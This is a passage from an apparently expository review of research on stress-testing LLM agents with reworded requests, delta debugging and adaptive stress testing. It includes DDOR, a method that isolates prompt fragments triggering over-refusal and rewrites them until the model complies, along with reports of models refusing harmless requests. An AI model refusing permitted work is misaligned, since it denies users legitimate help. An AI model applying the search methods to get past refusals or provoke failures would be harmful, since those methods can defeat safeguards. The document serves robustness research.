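| Formatting | presentation | A program turned the statements into a list |
| Distractor | presentation | A program inserted an irrelevant sentence |

"Meaning-bearing" refers to the words that the edit touches. The name is confusing, because none of the five edits should change the meaning. Replacing words with synonyms tests whether word choice causes the bad planning, and reordering tests whether sentence structure does. A paraphrase changes both, so it can't show which one is the cause.

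Zhang and Guo tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require combining several documents. Each model either wrote out its reasoning before answering or worked in the ReAct framework. Eight additional combinations brought the total to 68 configurations, each tested on 20 to 50 questions.

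For every configuration and type of edit, they calculated an inconsistency rate:

inconsistency rate = edited questions whose answer differs from the original run ÷ all questions

The gap is the average rate at which paraphrases and synonyms change the answer, minus the average rate for the three presentation edits. For example, if paraphrases change 40% of the answers, synonyms 30%, and the presentation edits 10%, 15% and 20%, the gap is 35 − 15 = 20 percentage points. Across the 68 configurations, the average gap was 18.90 points.

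### Matching edits by size

Paraphrases might change more answers only because they change more text. To test this, Zhang and Guo measured the edit distance for each edit, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and divided it by the length of the text. The result averaged about 0.48 for paraphrases and distractors, 0.28 for reordering, 0.26 for synonyms and 0.08 for formatting.

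Within each configuration, they sorted the edited questions into ten groups by edit distance and kept equal numbers from the two classes in each group. A group with six meaning-bearing edits and four presentation edits would contribute four of each. After matching, the average gap was 19.69 points, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 configurations. They also matched by the share of words changed, the change in length and an embedding model's estimate of similarity in meaning, and the gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

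The amount of changed text therefore doesn't explain the gap, but two edits of the same size can affect the meaning very differently. An example is the waiter's requirement "Opening the till comes before taking orders." Replacing "comes before" with "precedes" keeps the requirement but takes ten single-character changes in a sentence of 44 characters, an edit distance of 0.23. Replacing "before" with "after" reverses the requirement but takes only five changes, a distance of 0.11.

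Matching by edit distance also tends to pair paraphrases with distractors, since both change the question by about the same amount. But a distractor keeps every word of the original question, while a paraphrase of that size keeps few, and matching can't correct for any detail the paraphrase loses.

### What the gap measures

Paraphrasing can change an agent's answers without making it fail more often. If paraphrasing 100 questions turns ten wrong answers into correct ones and ten correct answers into wrong ones, the inconsistency rate is 20%, but the agent fails as often as before. Several of the models in the study were small and presumably often wrong, so many of the changes may have been from one wrong answer to another. The tasks also ask for a final answer, and the inconsistency rate doesn't measure whether a sequence of tool calls met the user's requirements.

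Zhang and Guo report no reruns of the unedited questions. Their reference is a single original run, so each inconsistency rate includes run-to-run variation, and we can't tell whether an edit such as a formatting change alters more answers than running the same question again. This affects the gap between the two classes' rates less, because the variation adds to both rates and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

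A bigger problem is that a program made the presentation edits by fixed rules, while a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms. The slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B then checked whether each rewording kept the same correct answer. Any paraphrase that changed the meaning but passed this check would have widened the gap.

The gap was also much larger for Qwen models. It averaged 11.10 points over the 48 configurations with other models, which implies about 40 points for the remaining 20. Ten models, three benchmarks and two agent designs make 60 configurations, 12 of them with Qwen, so the eight additional configurations must also have used Qwen, and they raise the overall average. It's unclear why Qwen models would have so much trouble with paraphrases generated by a model from their own family.

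Two other results make even the direction of the gap less certain. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro rejudged a sample of 1,486 of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, the two models agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By MiMo-V2.5-Pro's judgments, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 configurations, which is close to the half expected by chance, though each configuration contributed only about 41 decisions. In a separate analysis of 28 of the original configurations, the gap was positive in only 14, which is hard to reconcile with the main result, where it was positive in 64 of 68.

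From that analysis, Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap appears when a capable model works on a manageable task. They tested this in six new configurations with a new model, Qwen2.5-14B. The gap averaged 1.1 points where they expected one and 0.4 points where they didn't. They obtained their statistically significant confirmation by pooling these six configurations with the 28 old ones that had suggested the pattern.

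Zhang and Guo also compared the new model's reasoning step by step over 1,800 runs. After a paraphrase or synonym edit, the first action stayed the same, but the later reasoning drifted further from the original than it did after a presentation edit. Similarity to the original fell by an extra 5.6 points at the second step and 9.3 at the third. They call this "stealth divergence" and argue that it explains the changed answers. However, this model's answers showed almost no gap between the two kinds of edit, so the drift usually had little effect on the outcome.

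### Requests that call for action

Agents that have to carry out a request give a better test of planning. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, published in October 2026, tested email assistants on differently worded versions of the same task. These are invented examples for the request "Delete the last email from Priya":

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect | I don't really need that last email from Priya any more. |
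| Formal | Could you please delete the most recent email from Priya? |
| Casual | hey can u bin priyas last email |
| Verbose | Just out of a meeting, inbox is a mess, so could you delete Priya's last email, and then I really need a coffee. |
| Emotional | I've got two minutes and Priya's last email is STILL here, delete it. |
| Ungrammatical | Last email from Priya, you delete? |

GPT-5.4-mini wrote six candidates for each of these versions, all using different approaches. An indirect request, for instance, could state a wish or hint at a problem. To avoid repeating one phrase, the program gave priority to the candidate with the least used opening. The model also wrote four plain versions (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) as controls, because rewriting a request might affect the agent even when the style stays neutral.

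A program then rejected any version that lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. GPT-5.4 judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same thing as the original and had the intended style. For some styles, it also judged whether a person might have written the text. Two of the researchers separately labelled 120 versions and agreed every time about whether the request was the same.

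The two agent benchmarks were ToolTalk, with 50 conversations in which users ask for actions over several turns, and 90 email tasks from WorkBench. A ToolTalk conversation succeeds if the agent makes every required call and no incorrect action. WorkBench checks whether the final state of the database is right. Chen and colleagues ran every version three times, including the original, and averaged the results for each task before comparing them. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 52.7% of ToolTalk conversations and 90.7% of WorkBench tasks with the original wording, and the rewording changed this as follows:

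| Version | ToolTalk (points) | 95% interval | WorkBench (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −22.4 | −35.4 to −10.9 | −10.7 | −17.8 to −4.1 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −22.9 to −5.6 | −12.2 | −21.1 to −4.1 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −12.7 to +4.0 | −0.4 | −5.6 to +4.8 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | −13.3 to +4.0 | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.3 |
| Emotional | −8.7 | −18.7 to +0.7 | −8.5 | −15.6 to −1.9 |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3 | −18.7 to 0.0 | −4.1 | −9.6 to +1.5 |
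| Direct (control) | −2.0 | −9.3 to +4.0 | −2.6 | −8.1 to +2.6 |
| Concise (control) | −9.0 | −16.7 to −2.1 | +4.1 | −0.4 to +8.9 |
| Calm (control) | +1.3 | −4.7 to +7.3 | −1.9 | −6.7 to +3.0 |
| Grammatical (control) | −4.8 | −10.9 to +1.4 | −2.6 | −8.5 to +2.6 |

The strongest result is for indirect requests on ToolTalk, where the direct control lost only 2 points. Indirect wording also lowered the success rates of two other models, GPT-5.4-mini by 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6 by 14.3. Because these two succeeded on fewer than 40% of the original conversations, they lost 53% and 36% of their successes, compared with 43% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by 16.7 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, and the smaller drop could be chance.

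The effects of 8 or 9 points are less convincing. The concise version, one of the controls, lost 9 points on ToolTalk, so emotional and ungrammatical wording did about as badly there as a rewrite that was supposed to be neutral. Chen and colleagues also tested four varieties of English, which brings the total to 28 comparisons on the two benchmarks, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. We would expect one or two of the 28 to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

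The varieties were Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. A program applied grammatical features that linguists have documented for each variety, at the highest density, so the texts are deliberate worst cases and don't represent how people write. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model as well as on the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 14.7 points on ToolTalk with the Indian English versions and nothing with the Black South African ones. GPT-5.4-mini lost the most with the Black South African versions, at 18.0 points.

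The WorkBench result for indirect requests may include rewordings that failed the checks. Only 64 of the 90 indirect versions passed. The rest failed mostly because hiding the action often removed the detail that identified the right email. Yet the results list 90 tasks for this condition, with the same baseline as every other condition. If they include the 26 rejected versions, those alone could explain the 10.7-point decline, which amounts to fewer than ten tasks.

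### Actions the agents left out

Chen and colleagues also recorded which mistakes the agents made. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and 10.3 points with formal wording. The share of calls that were wrong didn't clearly change in either case. On WorkBench, which had 90 tasks run three times each, formal wording raised the number of runs with no tool call from 1 (0.4%) to 33 (12.2%). That increase is about enough to account for the whole loss in success.

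An agent that deletes the wrong email has recognised that the user wants something deleted, but it may have misread the details or planned the steps badly. An agent that calls no tool probably hasn't treated the request as an instruction. It might have taken "I don't really need that last email from Priya any more" as a comment, or asked for confirmation first. In that case, the developer should look at how the agent decides whether to act, rather than how it orders the steps. For example, the system prompt could explain that a stated wish counts as a request.

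Omissions are also easy to miss. When requests were worded formally, the share of WorkBench tasks with unwanted database changes fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, probably in part because the agent did less. A developer who monitored only harmful actions would conclude that the formal wording made the agent safer.

Some calls may also be missing because the rewriting turned commands into questions. The published rewriting instructions describe the input as a question about an email, and suggest formal openings such as "I wanted to check" and "Could you please confirm". If Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for WorkBench, a command to delete an email could have become "Could you please confirm that you have deleted Priya's last email?", which an agent could reasonably answer without deleting anything. GPT-5.4 accepted every formal WorkBench version as equivalent, but its instructions were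 also about comparing questions. Reading the formal requests that produced no call would show how often this happened.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to how explicitly the user states the request. Using a grammar parser, they found that the original request's main verb remained the main verb in only 5% of indirect versions on both benchmarks. For formal versions, the share was 27% on ToolTalk and 16% on WorkBench. But verbose versions on WorkBench had an even lower share, 14%, and lowered the agent's performance by only 1.9 points. Moving the main verb therefore can't be the whole explanation.

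Comparing the agent's calls with a reference list can also be misleading. On WorkBench, casual wording reduced the match between the two by 14.8 points, more than any other style, but success fell by only 0.4 points. The agent usually reached the right result through different calls, so a tester who judged success by the reference list would have wrongly reported that casual wording caused many more failures.

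Some effects of wording arise outside the language model. In a third test, the system searched a user's inbox and then answered a question from the emails it found. With BM25, a search method that matches words, verbose requests reduced accuracy by 26 points because the padding pushed the right email out of the top five results. With a search method that learns which terms matter, the loss was 3 points. A tester who saw only the request and the answer would see both losses as the same kind of sensitivity to long requests.

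### Vague, distracting and contradictory requests

The rewordings so far should leave the task unchanged. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, went further and made some requests vague or inconsistent. Their August 2026 benchmark also edits tool names, tool outputs and error messages, but the edits to user requests are the relevant ones here. One of its tasks asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo. The right tool calculates a route, and a similar one only estimates the travel time. These invented versions show the four kinds of edit:

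| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect | The expo starts soon and I'm still at the hotel. I'd take the metro if I knew which way to go. |
| Vague | I need to get from the hotel to the expo by rail. Show me the way. |
| Distracting | A colleague asked how long a taxi takes. I need the metro route from the hotel to the expo. |
| Contradictory or revised | Tell me how long the metro takes from the hotel to the expo. Actually, show me the route instead. |

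The vague version no longer mentions the metro, so the agent has to infer it. In the revised version, the agent has to decide which instruction to follow. The benchmark's rules define the correct choice in advance by specifying a primary target for each contradictory request. They also rate each edit as light, medium or heavy according to how much information it obscures.

Zheng and colleagues applied each edit at each strength to 48 tasks and tested seven models. These are the success rates for edited user requests:

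| Model | Unedited | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 100% | 99.0% | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97.9% | 95.3% | 83.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100% | 98.4% | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.9% | 96.9% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 93.2% | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 90.1% | 82.3% | 37.5% |

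Light edits, such as minor rephrasing, reduced the success rate by only about 3 points on average, while heavy edits halved it. Of the four kinds of edit, distracting context caused the most failures. These tasks need just one tool call, so they test whether an agent understands what the user wants, but not whether it can order several steps.

The benchmark also includes a program to find where each run went wrong. It checks in a fixed order whether the agent made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool, supplied the required arguments and gave them the right values. When one error led to another, the program records the earlier one as the primary error. For example, if the agent picked the travel-time tool and therefore gave it unsuitable arguments, the primary error is the choice of tool. By this method, 89.9% of the failures on edited user requests began with the wrong tool.

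To validate this, Zheng and colleagues took 98 failures from all parts of the benchmark and checked whether correcting the primary error would have rescued the task. It would have done so in 71 cases, but 48 of the 98 failures contained only one error, so correcting it was certain to work. Correcting the primary error rescued 23 of the other 50.

They also tried to fix failures on 30 edited user requests by telling GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step about the arguments. The model solved 21 with or without this instruction. This fits the diagnosis that the failures came from choosing the wrong tool, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The diagnosis would be better supported if an instruction about choosing tools reduced these failures. They had a similar result for renamed tools, where adding a familiar alias beside each name raised success from 21 of 30 to 30 of 30.

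The tester can see that the agent chose the travel-time tool, but not whether it did so because of the word "time", the colleague's question or the late revision. To find out, the tester still has to remove one of these at a time and rerun the query.

### Who decides that two requests mean the same

In PDoctor, the integer constraints guarantee that two versions of a query have the same correct plans, except when the grammar is occasionally ambiguous. Freely worded requests need a separate judgment of whether the meaning stayed the same. *AgentDiff* used a small language model for this, *Lost in the Request* used a much larger one with spot checks by two people, and *ToolRobustBench* used its designers' own rules.

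These judgments can be wrong often enough to matter. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a study of metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change as they should when the input changes, without needing a known correct answer. The study ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, including GPT-4. People examined 937 apparent violations and found that only about 62% were real failures. In some of the remaining cases, the edit had accidentally changed the meaning, and in others both outputs were acceptable despite their differences.

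Conversations add more opportunities for error, because a language model playing the user can depart from its task at any turn. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, audited 872 conversations from a benchmark that gives simulated users different traits. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated user made an error critical to the task. Their own method searches for user behaviour that makes agents fail, but excludes conversations in which the simulated user invalidates the task. People then reviewed 150 of the failures it had accepted and considered the task valid in 148. Careful checking can evidently remove most of these errors, at least when the judge can see the whole conversation.

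A reworded request can be valid but less clear than the original. GPT-5.4 and the two researchers who checked the email requests compared each new version with an original they already knew, but the agent gets only the new version. Someone who has just read "Delete the last email from Priya" will easily recognise the same wish in an indirect hint, but might not have known what to do with the hint alone.

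Zheng and colleagues tested whether a person could still recover the right answer from tool outputs with missing information, but they didn't test this for user requests. A person could recover at least part of the answer from all 20 lightly edited outputs, 14 of the 20 moderately edited ones and 7 of the 20 heavily edited ones. If heavily edited requests are similarly hard for people, a success rate of about 50% partly reflects the difficulty of the requests, not just the agent's planning.

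For the waiter's query, the tester could give the original to 20 people and the reworded version to 20 others, ask each person to order the four tasks, and check their answers with the same oracle used for the agent. If people do equally well on both versions but the agent fails more often on the new one, the wording is causing a problem for the agent but not for people. If people also do worse on the new version, it is less clear, and the agent's extra failures aren't good evidence of a lexical cause.

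The restaurant owner would still want to know about those failures, since real customers and staff write unclear requests too. The agent might fix them by asking a question, but WorkBench would count this as a failure because the question leaves the database unchanged. When a request really is ambiguous, the oracle should accept a sensible question, and the tester should let the agent continue once it has an answer.

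## Searching for the smallest or most damaging change

The rewording experiments tried a few edits that the testers had chosen in advance. But a long request may contain dozens of words and remarks that could have misled the agent, alone or together. Keeping or removing each of just ten phrases gives 1,024 versions of the query, so testers need a way to choose which ones to run. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing input until removing any remaining part would make the failure disappear. Adaptive stress testing searches combinations of edits for the most damaging ones.

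### Delta debugging

*Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes ddmin, a delta debugging algorithm that automatically reduces an input that crashes a program to a short example. In 1999, Mozilla's engineers had more than 370 open bug reports that someone had to reduce this way by hand. In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of HTML. ddmin reduced the actions to three and the page to a single line in 139 test runs.

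It works as follows:

1. Split the input into two parts and test each part alone. If one of them still fails, start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, test each complement, which is the input with one part removed. If a complement still fails, continue with it.
3. If nothing fails, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single element and no removal preserves the failure.

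The result is 1-minimal, meaning that the failure disappears if any one element is removed.

Suppose the waiter's query contains its usual three requirements and four remarks:

1. The first guests arrive at six.
2. The tablecloths are blue.
3. The chef is new.
4. Guests pay when they arrive.

The agent opens the till before setting the tables, perhaps to be ready for the first payment. To keep the example simple, assume that it does this whenever remarks 1 and 4 are both present, and otherwise always plans correctly. The requirements stay in the query throughout, and ddmin removes only remarks:

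| Test | Remarks in the query | Plan | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | correct | |
| 2 | 3, 4 | correct | Split into four parts |
| 3 to 6 | each remark alone | correct | Try the complements |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | correct | |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | wrong | Drop remark 2 |
| 9 | 1, 4 | wrong | Drop remark 3 and stop |

ddmin can stop because tests 3 and 6 have already shown that remarks 1 and 4 are harmless on their own. It took nine tests, while trying every selection of remarks would have taken 14.

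The savings are larger for longer inputs. For n elements, ddmin needs at most n² + 3n tests. If one element causes the failure whatever else is present, it needs at most 2 log₂ n. With 100 words, that is 10,300 tests in the worst case and 13 in the best. The result may not be the shortest failing input, because ddmin doesn't check whether it could still remove several elements at once.

Hildebrandt and Zeller also shrank a program that crashed a C compiler, from 755 characters to 77. Near the end, every further deletion made the program invalid C, so some of the remaining characters may have been needed only to keep it valid. Deleting parts of a query can cause a similar problem.

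### Fragments that make models refuse

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) applies ddmin to overrefusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Overrefusals are not planning failures, but they suit ddmin well because a refusal is still recognisable when most of the request is missing.

DDOR removes whole sentences first, then words from the last remaining sentence. It sends each shortened prompt to the model being tested, and a small judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal. The judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 394 of 400 replies. For the prompt "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search left only the word "kill". After another model replaced it with "terminate", the tested model answered the request.

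Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on two sets of prompts. XSTest has short, handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench has longer ones that a language model wrote. The search took about 11 calls per prompt on XSTest and 18 on OR-Bench. They then compared rewriting only the fragment with rewriting the whole prompt:

| | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a prompt | 8 words | 18 words |
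| Refusals that stopped after rewriting the fragment | 86% | 52% |
| Refusals that stopped after rewriting the whole prompt | 83% | 64% |

The XSTest result suggests that the fragments matter, but the comparison lacks a useful control. Rewriting an equally long phrase elsewhere in the prompt would show how often any small edit ends a refusal.

On OR-Bench, nearly half of the refusals continued, so many prompts probably had more than one trigger. Some prompts may also have deserved a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues had experts label 300 OR-Bench prompts, they found that the benchmark's filter had accepted 28% of the harmful ones as safe.

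They warn that a fragment that triggers a refusal on its own may not be the only cause, or even the reason the model refused the full prompt. One of their fragments is "loud explosion purposes?", which isn't a request. A model might refuse this fragment because it can't tell what the user wants, but have refused the full prompt because it mentions explosions.

The fragments still triggered refusals in new prompts. When another model wrote harmless requests around pairs of fragments, the six models refused an average of 57%, compared with 49% of the original OR-Bench prompts. But that model was also told to make the requests look sensitive, so we can't attribute all the refusals to the fragments. Aider, a coding assistant, refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests when running on GPT-5-mini, and rewriting the fragments eliminated 121 of those refusals.

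### Deleting a requirement makes the task easier

ddmin is less suitable for the requirements of a planning query, because deleting one makes more orders valid. Even an agent that orders the waiter's tasks at random then fails less often, although it can't have misread the deleted sentence:

| Requirements left | Valid orders | Failures when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| a before b, a before c, c before d | 3 | 87.5% |
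| a before c, c before d | 4 | 83.3% |
| a before b, c before d | 6 | 75.0% |
| a before b, a before c | 8 | 66.7% |
| any one of the three | 12 | 50.0% |
| none | 24 | 0% |

A real agent may also do better after a deletion just because there is less to get wrong. If it fails the full query and succeeds without the sentence about the till and taking orders, ddmin keeps that sentence as necessary for the failure. The developer might then reword it, even though the wording didn't cause the failure.

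In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested models that detect security flaws in source code. They used delta debugging to shrink each program as far as possible while the model still classified it as vulnerable. They tested only versions that compiled, then used a separate program to check whether the shortest one still contained the flaw. Often it didn't, so the model's classification must have depended on something else. The models detected over 90% of the vulnerable programs, but this fell to about 60% when a detection counted only if the flaw remained in the shortest version.

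A tester can do the same for a planning query by recomputing the valid orders after every deletion and comparing the agent with random guessing. If the agent fails 90% of the time when the only rule left is that opening the till comes before taking orders, it is doing much worse than chance. That would be a useful finding, and it might mean that the rule conflicts with what the agent has learned about how restaurants work. The tester would still have to try other wordings to find out whether the rule itself or its wording caused the failures.

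### Edits that keep the requirements

It is safer to delete only material that states no requirement, such as the remarks about the guests and the tablecloths, because the valid orders then stay the same at every step. The tester still has to check that the remaining text makes sense, since a later sentence may refer to the deleted one.

A requirement that already follows from the others is also safe to remove. A constraint solver can check for this by looking for an order that breaks the requirement but meets all the rest. If no such order exists, the requirement is redundant.

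The tester can test a sentence that isn't redundant by replacing it with an equivalent one instead of deleting it. ddmin allows this because Hildebrandt and Zeller define a "change" as anything that influences how a program runs. Their examples add or remove text, but a change can also be the choice between two wordings.

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, also searched for the difference between an input that fails and one that works. Suppose the agent fails when all three of the waiter's sentences use "comes before" but succeeds when they all use "precedes". The tester can put the original phrase back into one or two sentences at a time and see when the failure returns. If the failure returns whenever the kitchen sentence says "comes before", and never otherwise, that phrase in that sentence is a good candidate for a lexical cause.

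Three sentences give only eight combinations, so the tester could run all of them. The search becomes useful for requests with many phrases, but it still depends on the replacements being equivalent.

### When the same query fails only sometimes

ddmin assumes that each version either fails or doesn't. Hildebrandt and Zeller allow for a third result, "unresolved", for example when a shortened file makes a program stop for some other reason. But an agent can fail and succeed on exactly the same text, and ddmin never restores a part that it has deleted.

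Suppose the agent still fails 20% of the time on versions of the query without the harmful phrase. If ddmin tests ten such versions once each, there is an 89% chance that the agent fails on at least one. ddmin would then continue with that version and could no longer find the harmful phrase.

The tester could count a version as failing only if it fails twice in a row. This lowers the chance of such a mistake over ten versions to 34%. But a version that contains the harmful phrase and fails 60% of the time would fail twice in a row only 36% of the time, so ddmin would often reject a good deletion and end up with a fragment full of irrelevant words.

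Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used this kind of double check in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* to shrink the worked examples in a prompt while preserving the model's output. If the output matched once but not when they repeated the test, they marked the version as unresolved and kept looking. Across six models and two temperatures, ddmin removed between 38% and 87% of the characters. For Gemma 2 9B, it removed 64% at temperature zero and 73% at 0.5, so how much of a prompt is needed to preserve the output can vary with the sampling temperature as well as the model.

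Chance has an even larger effect when deletions remove requirements. Imagine running ddmin on the waiter's three sentences with an agent that guesses, using one run per version and updating the oracle after each deletion. If ddmin tests the sentences from first to last, it would return:

- only the first sentence in 50% of searches
- only the second in 25%
- only the third in 12.5%
- two or three sentences in the remaining 12.5%

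None of the sentences affects this agent's choices. ddmin returns the first one most often because it tests that sentence first, and a guess breaks any single requirement half the time. Shuffling the sentences before each search would reveal the problem, because ddmin would still most often return whichever sentence came first, regardless of its content.

A better test estimates each version's failure probability and accepts a deletion only if that probability stays close to that of the original query. If the estimate is too uncertain, the version counts as unresolved and ddmin keeps the part. With 100 runs per version, the nine tests in the example with four remarks would take 900 runs. The tester should then run the final version again, because the runs used to select it are more likely to contain lucky results.

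### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers had already used adaptive stress testing to look for failures in aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. The Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

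In the main experiment, a model drives a car on a simulated highway. At each step, it reads a description of its own car and the five nearest vehicles, then chooses whether to change lanes left or right, accelerate, slow down or carry on. Each choice is a single decision, so the task is simpler than planning a sequence of tool calls.

The search freezes the traffic at one moment and edits the prompt:

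- The state is the prompt's current settings. They record which of the four readings (position, speed, acceleration and lane) it contains, whether the readings are noisy, which driving style it asks for, whether it includes examples of past decisions and whether the details are in random order.
- There are nine actions. The search can choose the cautious or the aggressive driving style, remove any one of the four readings, remove the examples, add noise or shuffle the details.
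- The reward is the increase in undesirability, U, after an action:

reward = U(new settings) − U(old settings)

At least one reading has to remain, so there are 15 possible selections of readings. Each of the other four settings has two options, which gives 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompts for each moment.

The model answers five times under each setting. One version of U is the normalised entropy of these answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the possible actions:

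H = −(1/log 5) × Σ (C_a/5) log(C_a/5)

Here C_a is the number of answers that chose action a, and the sum includes only actions chosen at least once. If all five answers are "accelerate", H is 0. If three are "accelerate" and two are "slow down", H is 0.42. The reward for an edit that changed the first result to the second would therefore be 0.42.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a similar diversity score and a measure of bad outcomes based on the simulator's reward for driving fast without collisions. Bad outcomes are closer to planning failures than entropy is, because entropy is zero if the model accelerates into another car all five times and high if it alternates between two safe choices.

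Testing all 240 prompts at 20 moments would take 24,000 answers, which they estimate could cost over $100, so they used Monte Carlo tree search to avoid trying every prompt. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of edits. The program extends branches with high rewards more often, but also tries some it has explored less. It stores the model's answers to avoid paying for the same settings twice.

### What the tree search found

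Chakraborty and colleagues built trees for 20 moments with three small models. A "whole" tree covered almost all the settings, while the "deep" and "shallow" trees each covered about a quarter. The table gives the share of visited settings under which the model chose at least three different actions in five answers, when entropy guided the search:

| Model | Whole | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
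| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Qwen was much more consistent than the other two. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searches using the smaller trees can be efficient and match the results of using the whole tree.

But we would expect a random quarter of the settings to give the same percentages as the whole tree, because the tree covers nearly every setting. The guided search found three or more actions only slightly more often than this in some cases, and less often in others, so by this measure it had little or no advantage over random sampling. The comparison isn't quite fair to the search, because it was maximising entropy and not the number of different actions.

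A later version of the study by Chakraborty and colleagues adds a more direct comparison for Qwen, using two random methods. One picks from the 240 settings without repeating any, and the other builds a tree from random edits. The tree search visits about 120 settings at each moment. Random selection has a good chance with this many tests, since half the settings should include about half of the undesirable ones. Guided search is more useful when there are far too many combinations to test a large share of them.

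Chakraborty and colleagues used the trees to predict when a model would be uncertain in new traffic situations, with mixed results. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that an uncertain moment gets a higher warning score than a certain one, so guessing would give 50%. AUC ranged from 45% to 88%. The whole tree did best for Qwen, but a smaller one did best for each of the other models. Twenty moments are probably too few to cover the range of traffic situations a model might be used in.

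The method was also tested on Qwen in two other tasks, steering a robot through a crowd and landing a simulated spacecraft. Many of the edited prompts in the robot task made the robot move away from its goal or exceed the speed limit. All the models in the search experiments had at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

Shuffling the details keeps all the information, so any effect on the decision comes from presentation. Removing the speeds of other cars takes away information that a good driver needs, much like deleting a requirement, and asking for a more aggressive style changes the task itself. A higher U after either of the last two edits does not necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the prompt.

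### A fragment or a map

Delta debugging finds a short part of one failed request that is enough to make the agent fail. In the waiter's query, this was the pair of remarks about when guests arrive and pay. The restaurant's owner could remove or rewrite those remarks, but wouldn't know whether they would also make the agent fail on other queries.

Testing every combination of settings shows how each feature affects the agent in combination with the others. In the driving experiment, 120 of the 240 prompts give their details in the usual order, and the other 120 have the same combinations of other settings but shuffle the details. With five answers per prompt, each group has 600 answers, enough to estimate the average effect of shuffling on a failure rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The tester could also check whether the order matters only when the examples are missing.

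A guided search is less suitable for estimating these averages because it favours settings that look bad. Shuffled prompts, for example, may appear often in the tree because they do harm, or because they happened to come up alongside a different edit that does. Testing all the settings, or a random sample of them, is a better way to estimate the average effect, while the guided search is better suited to finding extreme cases.

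Extreme results also need to be checked. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the time under each of 240 settings. If we run each setting five times, we would expect two or three to fail every time by chance. New runs would show that these settings are no worse than the rest. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* also searches for the worst-case deceptive names, so its results are weak evidence of how often users would choose such harmful words.

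The owner could use both methods on the waiter's query. A search over wordings, professions, sentence orders and irrelevant remarks might find four edits that together raise the failure probability from 30% to 90%. ddmin could then undo different subsets of these edits and test whether the remaining ones still have this effect. If only the profession and the sentence order are necessary, the owner can ignore the wording and the remarks. All versions have the same three valid orders, so undoing an edit never makes the task easier for an agent that guesses.

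## Asking what would have happened had the user phrased it differently

Suppose the restaurant's owner still wants to know whether the query's wording caused Friday's failure, when the agent opened the till before setting the tables. As in the earlier example, failure probabilities of 60% for the original query and 20% for a reworded one only place the chance that the rewording would have prevented it between two thirds and one. The general formula comes from Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*. With p for the failure probability of the original query and p′ for that of the edited one, it is:

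max(0, p − p′) / p ≤ chance of prevention ≤ min(p, 1 − p′) / p

They prove that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions, however many runs the estimates of p and p′ are based on.

A fresh run of the reworded query doesn't answer the owner's question, because it gives the agent new random draws and perhaps a slower booking system or different reservations. The owner is asking about the same episode, meaning Friday's run with all its chance events and circumstances, and only the query changed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws the same distinction for predicted traffic scenes. Adapted to queries, it is:

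- Fresh run: P(outcome | new query)
- Same episode: P(outcome under the new query | everything observed on Friday)

### Friday's run in three steps

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a noise term, which represents whatever the listed causes don't determine. Once the noise terms are fixed, the equations give one outcome for each query.

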